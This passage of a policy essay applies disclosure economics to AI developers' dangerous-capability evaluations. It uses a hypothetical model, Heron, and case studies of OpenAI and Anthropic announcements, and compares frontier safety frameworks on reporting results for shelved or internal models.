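Dangerous capability evaluations often violate the assumption made so far that everyone agrees on which scores are good news. A high score on a test of finding software flaws may convince investors that a model is valuable and a regulator that it needs restrictions.

*Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a company whose choice of financing is visible to both investors and a competitor. Information that pleases investors may lead the competitor to act in ways that hurt the company. Whether the company reveals what it knows therefore depends on its combined returns from both audiences, not just on how good it looks to investors.

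Wagenhofer (1990), in *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent*, applied a similar idea to disclosure. In his model, a company wants a high share price but also wants to keep an opponent from taking costly action against it. He found that full disclosure is always a possible outcome, but that there can be others in which the company withholds some of its information, and that the withheld information can fall into two separate ranges.

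In an invented example, Heron's cyber score runs from 0 (unable to attack anything) to 1 (extremely able), and everyone knows the company has the score. Investors value the company at $1 million for each hundredth of a point they expect, so an expected score of 0.9 is worth $90 million. If the company publishes a score above 0.7, a regulator imposes restrictions that cost it $50 million, but the regulator does not act if the company publishes nothing.

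In one stable outcome, the company hides scores below 0.4 and scores between 0.7 and 0.9. The lower range is twice as wide as the upper one, and the ranges average 0.2 and 0.8, so the average hidden score is 0.4. Investors who see no score therefore value the company at $40 million. With a score of 0.5, the company would publish and be worth $50 million. With a score of 0.8, it would stay silent, because publishing would leave it worth only $30 million after the $50 million cost of the restrictions. With a score of 0.95, it would publish and accept the restrictions, because it would still be worth $45 million.

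In this outcome, a third of silent companies have a model above the regulator's line and two-thirds have a weak one. Companies stay silent even though everyone is certain a result exists, so registering the test would not be enough to end the silence. Full disclosure is also stable, because if investors valued a silent company at zero, every company with a positive score would publish. The example does not determine which of these outcomes will occur.

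Alarming results can also appeal to customers, which makes it less surprising that companies sometimes publish them. When OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra on a test of turning software flaws into attacks, the score was both a warning and evidence that the model could help customers with legitimate security work. OpenAI's policy and the planned release were also reasons to publish, so we can't tell from this case how much commercial appeal mattered.

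### Costs, rivals and failed runs

Publishing also has drawbacks. Staff have to prepare the report, competitors may learn from it, and details of a dangerous test may help an attacker. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that such drawbacks can lead a company to withhold some information even when everyone knows it exists. In the safety score example, suppose 1 is the most reassuring result, *q* equals 1, and publishing causes the company a loss equivalent to 0.05 points. The company will then hide any score below 0.1. At that cut-off, publishing yields 0.1 minus 0.05, and silence yields the average of the hidden scores, which is also 0.05. If the loss from publishing doubles, the cut-off doubles too.

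A missing result is hardest to interpret when the developer could not safely publish it in full. A report that reveals how to break into a power grid might do so much harm that even a well-intentioned company would withhold the details. Outsiders can still draw conclusions if the company publishes a verdict without the method, but if it publishes neither, they can't easily tell whether it is withholding the result out of concern for safety or out of embarrassment.

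A company may also want to hide good news from its competitors. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms competing on a two-stage project, where neither knows whether the first stage is possible. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose the solution and collect a reward, but the other firm can then start on the second stage too. Each firm pays to keep working on the first stage, and either may quit without the other seeing.

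Song and Zhao found that a firm discloses an early success, withholds a later one and eventually quits if it has had no success. As time passes without news, each firm becomes more doubtful that the first stage is possible. A firm that solves it late therefore has reason to keep quiet in the hope that the other gives up. Outsiders could not distinguish that firm from one that is still trying or has already quit.

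The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a developer can report a score without revealing how it trained the model. But competitors can still learn from a score that an approach works. An outsider who hears nothing about a large training run therefore has weak grounds for assuming it failed, especially if the company can use the finished model internally.

Many runs fail or produce a model that the company no longer wants. Suppose an announced run has a 30% chance of ending without a model worth testing, and companies never report such failures. Even if every other run leads to a test, *q* can't rise above 0.7, and the cut-off stays at about 0.35. Outsiders can't tell a company that is withholding a poor result from one whose run failed. If developers routinely published a one-line notice when they abandoned a run, fewer silent companies would have an innocent explanation, and outsiders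 could draw firmer conclusions from the remaining silence.

All these models leave out a great deal. Verrecchia's survey of the field, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), found no comprehensive theory, only a collection of "highly stylized" models that each explained a small part of the problem. The cut-offs above are best used to compare situations, such as silence after a plan and silence after a completed test, because they can't give the probability that a particular company is hiding a dangerous result.

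### Whether people distrust silence enough

Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough of missing results. If they treat a missing result as neutral, a company with a mediocre score has no reason to publish it.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Both knew the sender had seen the number, so receivers had no reason to think a silent sender was uninformed.

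In theory, only senders with a 1 should be willing to stay silent, so receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing. If receivers responded to silence by guessing 3, the average of all five numbers, senders with 4 or 5 would report. The average of the remaining numbers would be 2, so senders with 3 would report as well. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so senders with 2 would also report.

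In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. When asked what they expected receivers to do, senders were accurate on average, and their expectations were closely related to how much they withheld. This suggests that senders stayed silent because they correctly expected receivers not to be suspicious enough.

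A game with five numbers is much simpler than a system card, and professional readers such as regulators and security researchers may be more careful than the participants. But receivers in the game had an easier task than readers of AI announcements, since they knew that a result existed and which numbers the sender wanted them to guess. Readers of AI announcements also get little of the feedback that made receivers more suspicious, because a withheld score may never become public.

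In the worked example, the developer hides many more scores even if only some readers are trusting. Suppose *q* is 0.99, and half the readers ignore the silence and still expect a score of 0.5, while the other half draw the right conclusion from it. If the developer cares about the average expectation across both groups, it would hide scores below about 0.34, compared with 0.09 if every reader drew the right conclusion.

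A VoxEU column that cites the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". For AI tests, someone could publish a list of completed evaluations with a blank beside each missing result. That would help readers who currently notice only what companies choose to publish. The list would also need to show when each result was due and whether the company had explained the delay, since readers can be too suspicious as well as too trusting.

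### Whether a duty to disclose deters testing

The main objection to requiring developers to publish every result they have is that they may run fewer tests. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) sets out this problem for a seller who can choose whether to test a product and whose choice buyers can't see.

If testing is free and no law requires disclosure, a seller can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so testing can only help. Buyers therefore assume that the seller has tested, and they read silence as bad news. This pushes sellers to disclose their results, a process called unravelling. If the law instead requires sellers to publish any result, and they obey, a seller who says nothing must have run no test. Buyers then have no reason to think the product worse than average, so the seller can safely choose not to test.

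The safety score shows roughly how large this effect is. Without a duty to publish, and with *q* at 0.5, outsiders expect a score of 0.41 from a silent developer. A developer that tests can publish anything above 0.41 and hide the rest, which raises its average standing to 0.59, a gain of about 0.17. With a duty to publish, outsiders expect 0.5 from a developer that has not tested, and a developer that tests also averages 0.5. Testing then does nothing for its reputation on average, so even a small cost of testing could deter it. If a bad score would also bring restrictions, the developer would have a reason to avoid testing.

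Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, added the cost of gathering information and reached a more favourable view of disclosure duties. Sellers can spend too much on gathering information if they may profit from good news and hide bad news. Some of this effort only changes how the gains from a sale are divided, so society loses little if it stops. Shavell concluded that a duty to disclose was generally desirable for sellers, but saw a stronger case against imposing it on buyers, who might stop looking for valuable information if they had to share it.

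Tests for dangerous capabilities differ from the tests in these economic models because many of the people at risk neither buy nor sell the product. If an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, the victims may never have heard of it. Neither the developer's profits nor its customers' caution will fully reflect how much a test would benefit those people. A fall in testing could therefore do more harm here than in an ordinary sale, so anyone proposing a duty to publish has to take seriously the objection that it could reduce testing.

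The objection is strongest against a duty to publish without a duty to test. If the law also requires the test, a developer can't avoid a bad result by skipping it. If outsiders can see that developers comply, *q* is close to 1, and a missing result becomes evidence that the developer has either withheld something or broken the law. Developers also have their own reasons to test. They need to know which safeguards a model requires, and an accident could harm them far more than an embarrassing score.

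A developer that is required to test its model can still influence the result. If it must publish a biological risk score, it has a reason to put little effort into elicitation, so the rule would need to set a minimum standard or assign the work to an outside tester. To limit costs, lawmakers could require cheap tests for all models and laboratory trials only for those that score high on them, although developers would then have a reason to aim for low scores on the cheap tests too.

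## When an announcement tells the public what a model can do

In the economic models, a result was a number on a scale that everyone understood. A real announcement may instead be a warning, a set of finished proofs or a measurement that mainly makes sense to the company's own engineers. Any rule that requires "disclosure" has to specify which of these is enough. Most of them aren't if disclosure means telling an outsider what an identified model can do, though some are still well worth having.

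### Six questions

The test below is unofficial, and others might reasonably weigh its parts differently. The examples again use Heron, the imaginary model.

| Question | Falls short | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Does it identify the model? | "Our latest research model" | "The Heron snapshot of 3 June, which our staff now use" |
| Does it state an ability? | "A step change in security work" | "Heron broke into fully updated company networks without human help" |
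| Does it give the method and elicitation? | "In internal testing" | "Refusals removed, command line available, 20 attempts at each of 50 networks" |
| Does it allow comparison? | "A record score" | "Heron broke into 31 networks, last year's model into 4 and a professional team into 38" |
| Does it arrive in time to act on? | A report three months after staff start using Heron | A report before they start |
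| Does it permit checking? | "Experts were impressed" | An outside tester repeats the test on the same snapshot |

The questions about identity and ability determine whether an announcement is a capability disclosure. The other four determine how far to trust it and who can use it. A company could clear this low bar with one specific sentence and no evidence. But unlike a vague phrase such as "a step change", a specific sentence can turn out to be false, and the company then has to answer for it.

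Announcements should describe the test method in more detail than companies usually provide. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to reading launch-day scores, treats a score as the output of a function with four inputs: the model, its settings, the harness (the code that connects the model to the test and gives it tools) and the scoring rule. Changing any of them can change the score a lot. An announcement that says only "Heron got 61%" identifies the model but omits the settings, harness and scoring rule.

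### What the statement is for

An announcement can fail several of these questions and still be useful to somebody. Suppose Heron's makers write, "Heron may be able to break into electricity networks. We are still testing." If early repairs cost a network operator $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, they are worth making once the operator thinks a successful attack is more than 5% likely. A warning that raises the operator's estimate from 2% to 10% is therefore enough to justify the repairs, even without a score or a method. The warning has to come early and identify the right danger. It can occasionally be wrong, although an operator who has paid for repairs after three false alarms may ignore the fourth warning.

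A researcher who wants to know how quickly models are improving at cyberattacks learns almost nothing from the same sentence. Evidence of that improvement needs a method, a comparison and preferably a check by someone outside the company.

Holding a company to its announcement requires an identified model, a date and a criterion fixed beforehand. "The June snapshot of Heron did not reach our biological risk threshold" is poor evidence on its own, but it is a good basis for accountability because an outside tester could later show that the snapshot did meet the published definition.

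### Astra and "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that Astra met the highest cyberattack threshold, but it did not say what the model could definitely do. A developer may say "cannot rule out" because the model did alarmingly well, or because the tests were too easy, too few or too early to settle the matter. If a company uses the phrase whenever it sees at least a 10% chance that a model meets the threshold, readers learn only that its estimate is at least 10%. A company with poor tests will also have to use the phrase for weak models that better tests would have cleared.

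OpenAI's actions made its warning more credible. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that the company was pausing some of its work on Astra, possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. A pause costs money, so a company has less reason to stage one than to write a dramatic press release. But OpenAI also said it would eventually release Astra, which made the warning partly a product preview.

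Defenders had 25 days from the warning until OpenAI's confirmation on 1 September, and 27 until the first customers got the model. They could use that time only for general measures, such as speeding up software updates, because they could not learn from a bare threshold statement which systems to protect first. The September statement counts as a capability disclosure because it reported whether the model had reached a defined threshold and included some results. On its own, it would have been a poor warning because it came only two days before the release.

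The two statements worked better together than either could have alone. If the August evaluations really were preliminary, OpenAI could not have published the full results then, and if it had waited for them, defenders would have lost three and a half weeks. The August statement also raised a question with a definite answer, so anyone could have noticed if OpenAI had released Astra without mentioning the threshold again.

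### Proofs from models that outsiders can't use

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he believed was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude and also published it in Lean.

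A Lean proof is unusually easy to check. But as Hindustan Times explained in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean confirms only that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file, not that this claim is the famous problem. Someone could prove a weaker statement and call it the Riemann Hypothesis. In this case, Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before Alpöge announced his proof. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

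Checking the proof took about a day, although it runs to some 17 million lines. On 21 November the two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that their communities ran several independent proof checkers, two of which have been formally proved not to accept an incorrect argument. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

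Some complete re-checks were still running on 22 November, according to a log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT cited in Menow's French report, *Claude face à Riemann*. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Still, few claims about an AI system's output have had a check this strong. In the same month, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported that mathematicians had not yet fully vetted OpenAI's two-month-old proof about the equations of fluid motion.

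All this checking concerned the theorem, and it tells outsiders much less about the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the system as an unreleased "research" version of Claude. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Alpöge's announcement did not say which version he had used and that Anthropic had not yet commented publicly on the claim. The first of the six questions therefore remains unanswered. If Anthropic releases a new Claude next year, nobody outside the company will know whether it is the one that worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

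The ability was also that of Alpöge and Claude working together. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that proof uses calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers. By his account, Alpöge devised a series of transformations to replace this step, and Claude calculated how many of them the argument needed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", but also that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His is the only account of who did what, and he could not fully judge Claude's share when he gave it. Menow adds that the material includes no procedure that a member of the public could repeat with a Claude subscription.

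A large collection of results also doesn't show how often a model succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. A model that solves 722 problems out of 1,000 is far more reliable than one that solves 722 out of 100,000, but both could produce the same manuscripts. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, made a related complaint about an earlier mathematics result from an internal OpenAI model. It argued that to show the new model was an advance, OpenAI would have needed a control, meaning evidence that older models could not do the same thing. Otherwise, the result might reflect a wide search through open problems until something worked. This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years, but it is still unclear how much an older model could have contributed with Alpöge steering it.

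A fixed exam avoids part of the difficulty. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model, also unnamed, wrote proofs for the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Willison reported that OpenAI shared the proofs and said the model had used no tools. The olympiad sets six problems, so readers knew how many the model had publicly attempted and could compare its result with those of the human contestants. The result was much less spectacular than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but in some ways it was better evidence of what a model can do.

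The proofs are strong warnings because they show that some system inside each company can do at least this much, with an unknown amount of help and at unknown cost, before anyone outside can use it. Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told her. But a theorem about prime numbers doesn't show whether the same model can write a computer virus, so readers know they should worry but can't tell which dangerous abilities the model has.

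### The o3 preview

In December 2024, OpenAI previewed a version of o3 with impressive scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The version it released under the same name the following April did not match those scores.

Computing time partly explains gaps like this. Second Thoughts writes in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* that, as it understands it, the preview had a low-compute mode, in which o3 tried each problem 6 times and picked what seemed the best answer, and a high-compute mode, in which it did the same with 1,000 attempts. A model that solves a puzzle on 1% of attempts has about a 6% chance of at least one correct answer in 6 attempts and is almost certain to have one in 1,000. It must then recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, so the real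 gain is smaller. A high-compute score may accurately reflect what a rich user could get out of the model but be of little use to everyone else.

*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reproduces findings on the released version of o3 from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles. At "high" reasoning, o3 and the smaller o4-mini often returned no answer, so ARC Prize left those runs off its leaderboard. At the other settings, neither model scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a newer and harder set of puzzles. That figure does not correct the December preview, though it is often cited that way, because the preview used a different set.

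Two measurements of the same model on the same test can differ widely. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a sister model, scored 32% on FrontierMath with high reasoning and a Python tool, while Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, measured 11%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have thought the model scored about three times as high as Epoch AI found. Different tools, computing budgets or selections of problems could each produce such a gap without anyone misreporting anything.

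OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of o3 counted as a capability disclosure because it named a model and reported what the model had done. OpenAI later released a different version under the same name, and people kept citing the old scores. A short note at release giving both versions' scores on the same tests would have prevented most of this confusion.

### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards predict text they have not seen in training. Leading developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt prediction of unseen text as a common measure and to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

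Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Give a trained model a passage of *n* tokens and let *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ be the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next. The *cross-entropy loss* is:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

*Perplexity* is exp(*L*), that is, the number *e* raised to the power *L*. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for the loss itself.

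Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a four-token passage. The natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −3.32, so the average loss per token is 0.83 and the perplexity is 2.3. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.3 equally likely options. More than two-thirds of the loss comes from the token with a probability of 0.1. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a loss of 0.

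The table gives OpenAI's figures in the first column of numbers. The other two follow by arithmetic, on the usual assumption of natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing new mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
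| Next levels that Pachocki discusses | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

These small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model that predicts text better can also compress it further, because a program can store a predictable token in fewer bits, which is why Pachocki describes models as compressors. At a loss of 0.76, the same text takes up about 16% less space than at 0.91. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the better model gives the true text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher.

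Pachocki tied some of the loss values to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw powerful abilities emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that after it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a Slack thread. If the same model wrote the October manuscripts, outsiders still don't know its name, though they now have its loss and its theorems.

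Pachocki matched these abilities to loss values afterwards, and wrote that nobody could have predicted which would appear at which level. According to Free Press Journal's summary of his argument, he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If a company announced that a run had finished at 0.69, the public would know that pre-training had achieved a low loss, but not whether the model had become dangerous.

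Loss is an average over all tokens, so it may barely change when a model improves at a skill that depends on very few of them. Suppose one token in every 1,000 marks a decisive step in reasoning about a security flaw, and a new model raises its probability of getting each of those right from 5% to 50%. That improvement could turn a harmless model into a capable attacker, but the average loss would fall by about 0.002, too little to show up in figures with two decimal places. Another model could lower its loss by five times as much just by predicting punctuation and routine comments better.

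OpenAI's models became more capable during a period when their loss hardly changed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Anyone who relied on the loss alone would have missed most of that progress. Pre-training improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a large drop in loss by GPT-6.2 and a further drop for the next internal model.

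Pachocki conceded this limit. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes four weaknesses of the metric from his post. Two of them are that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity, and that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about.

A third problem is that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their figures are hard to compare. The figures also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, though not the difference in test data. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that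 the graph may not correct for this.

The last weakness is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so the minimum is above zero. If the minimum is 0.3, the move from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about a quarter of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.6, the same move removed about half. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten near the minimum even as small gains bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a slowing curve could reassure people when they should be most concerned.

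Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement. OpenAI took the text from its own internal code and kept it out of training. It can't easily publish the text without exposing its software and letting future models train on it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, and notes OpenAI's admission that the held-out sample is small. Such an artefact could arise if newer models train on material that more closely resembles this code, because their scores would then improve faster than their general ability. A second data set, which an outside group could hold, would help settle the question.

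Mowshowitz mainly objects that perplexity misses at least half the picture, because it measures only pre-training, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. He still thinks the measure is highly useful and wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores, even if readers can at first compare each company's models only with its own earlier ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thanked OpenAI for the information and added, "More than Anthropic did!" His praise was for OpenAI's openness, not for the quality of the measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

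Judged by the six questions, the loss figures work well as an outcome report but poorly as a capability disclosure. They identify most of the models, allow comparison among them and reached the public before OpenAI had released the newest one. But they don't show any ability that matters to people outside the company, and those people can't check them. They offer little accountability so far, because Pachocki proposed common limits without naming a first limit or a date. If developers adopt a limit, they will have a reason to shift their effort to post-training, because the loss figures don't measure gains made there.

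### Whether partial statements help

A large part of the case for partial statements is that developers can make them sooner. OpenAI could warn about Astra in August because it did not wait for final results, and it could publish a loss figure for a model without knowing everything the model could do. If OpenAI had been required to publish a complete report or nothing, it would have stayed silent in both cases, and outsiders learn little from silence when they don't know whether a result exists.

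Critics can also use partial data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than popular forecasts imply. He wrote that he used little from Anthropic because it had released less. OpenAI's disclosures were therefore more than advertising, since they supplied evidence against the most dramatic claims about its own technology. Kokotajlo's remark suggests that such disclosures can also embarrass competitors into releasing data of their own.

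The suspicion of advertising is still fair. Alpöge announced his proof in the week that Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical interpretation. He may well be right about his motives, but investors could read the news whatever he intended. Warnings may also attract customers, but they can cost a company money. Axios cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to tone down his talk of doom. Readers can't determine the motive from the announcement, so they do better to look at what it contains.

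Pachocki acknowledged that his figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Rivals can learn from them that gains from pre-training have resumed, and roughly how fast, but can't place their own models on the curve because the test data are private. Outsiders can't check the figures for the same reason. A common test set would help outsiders check them, but it would also help competitors compare their models with OpenAI's.

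The most serious objection is that a partial statement may replace a full report. Sam Altman called the perplexity post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". A company that has just released a loss curve and hundreds of theorems looks very open, but the public can't learn from either whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. If the company keeps the model internal, it may never publish a system card.

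Companies should keep making partial statements, but regulators, journalists and customers should treat each one as the first part of a report. Each statement should name the model snapshot, list the tests still to come and give a date for them. For the Riemann proof, Anthropic could add how many attempts Claude made, how much computing they took and whether an earlier version of Claude had failed at the same steps. It could do this without releasing the model or explaining how the model was trained.

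## What developers have promised to report

When a company publishes a partial report, outsiders can insist on the rest only if the company has promised a full report or the law requires one. Developers have made many such promises since 2023. Most promises to publish test results take effect when a company releases a model, so they are weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

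### Promises made to governments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report would describe the company's safety evaluations, the model's limitations and its effects on society, such as unfair bias. The promise covered only models more powerful overall than those already available, such as GPT-4. Companies could also leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.

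This promise covers only public releases, so it does not apply to a model that stays inside the company. A separate White House commitment, to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies, was not limited to public releases, but it did not include sharing that information with the public.

Words such as "significant" can exclude released models too. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch it would not publish one because the model was not a frontier model.

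At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during training where appropriate, and to publish a safety policy explaining how they would do it. METR counts four more companies that have joined since. The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out these commitments, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases, they were still supposed to give the details to trusted bodies, such as their own governments.

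None of these commitments depends on a release. But a company can be open about how it carries them out by describing its testing procedure in full, without publishing any results. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress before the next summit, in Paris, it described its policy as a guide to the "safe deployment" of its most advanced models. This description put the emphasis back on release, although the policy also contains some duties that begin earlier.

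### What the policies require for a shelved model

The table compares the two sets of commitments with the policies of three leading developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) quotes the key wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Promise | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Exceptions | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | "Significant" public release | Safety tests, limitations, effects on society | None stated | Dangerous findings | Not covered |
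| Seoul, 2024 | None tied to a model | How the company carries out its commitments | None for test results | Added risk, commercial secrets | Covered in principle, but no results required |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* version 2 | "Major deployments" | Factors behind the decision to deploy | None stated | Redactions for safety or trade secrets | Probably not covered |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3 | The calendar | Overall risk and safeguards | Every three to six months | Redactions | Possibly covered while in use |
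| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.0 | A capability threshold and a "material risk to overall public safety" | Information for governments | None stated | The company only "aims" to share | Covered, but with no promise to the public |

Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, illustrates these differences in practice. Suppose its testers conclude in July that it could give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. In October the company shelves the model, but its engineers keep using it.

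Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this result would probably put Heron at the "High" level, which requires security controls during development and strong safeguards before deployment. Staff would put the test results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards. However, OpenAI's promise to publish covers major deployments, and Heron has not had one, so the public would probably get nothing. OpenAI could decide that use by thousands of employees was a major deployment, but outsiders could not hold it to that interpretation.

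If Heron reached the top level, "Critical", OpenAI would need safeguards to protect the model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", but it would still not have to publish the result before release. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to alert anyone when a model becomes Critical, so OpenAI's public warning about Astra in August 2026 appears to have gone further than its policy required.

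In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to European law and applies to internal models only in some cases. Unlike the older policy, it uses legal thresholds for computing power, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Someone who wanted Heron's results would first have to work out which document applied.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which explain how its models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards fit together. It also publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, but these contain plans for safety work rather than test results, so they wouldn't show what Heron can do. A Risk Report might, because it comes out at regular intervals whether or not the company has launched anything. A December report could cover Heron if employees were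 still using it and it added to the company's overall risk, but a report on current risks could reasonably leave it out if the company had switched it off in October.

Google DeepMind's policy would require the least disclosure in this case. The company would not aim to tell a government about a shelved model that posed no material risk to public safety, which might be true of one kept on a well-protected computer. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company does not commit to publishing evaluation results.

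Some people at all three companies would know about Heron. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which compares their policies, describes how Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board, Google DeepMind sends response plans to internal safety councils, and OpenAI's advisory group reports to company leaders and a board committee. A company that shelved Heron would therefore have an internal document about what the model could do. The company would need to do some work to publish it, mainly removing secrets and dangerous details, but would not need to repeat the tests.

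Some companies already write internal evaluation reports on a schedule. According to Stelling and colleagues, G42 promises detailed reports on its capability evaluations at least every six months, but it sends them to its own governance board and executives. A regular public summary of these reports would cover shelved models without any new testing.

### How a report can fail to become due

A company can withhold Heron's results without breaking its policy or its promises. Suppose its policy requires tests before release, and it has promised to publish a report at release. It tests Heron and gives the results to senior staff, who decide against releasing it, perhaps because of those results. The report never becomes due because Heron is never released.

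Leaving shelved models unreported also distorts what the public learns from the released ones. Suppose a company trains ten models and three of them cross a biological threshold. It shelves two of those and releases the other eight with full reports. Readers will find one dangerous model in eight, when the true figure is three in ten. A careful company that shelves all three will appear never to have built a dangerous model, even though its experience would be especially useful to other developers.

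The problem would grow if companies stopped releasing their best models. Mills reported in November 2026 that people at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The companies might have good safety reasons for this. But promises that depend on release would then cover only the weaker models, while the companies used the strongest ones to do research internally.

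### Whether release is the right moment

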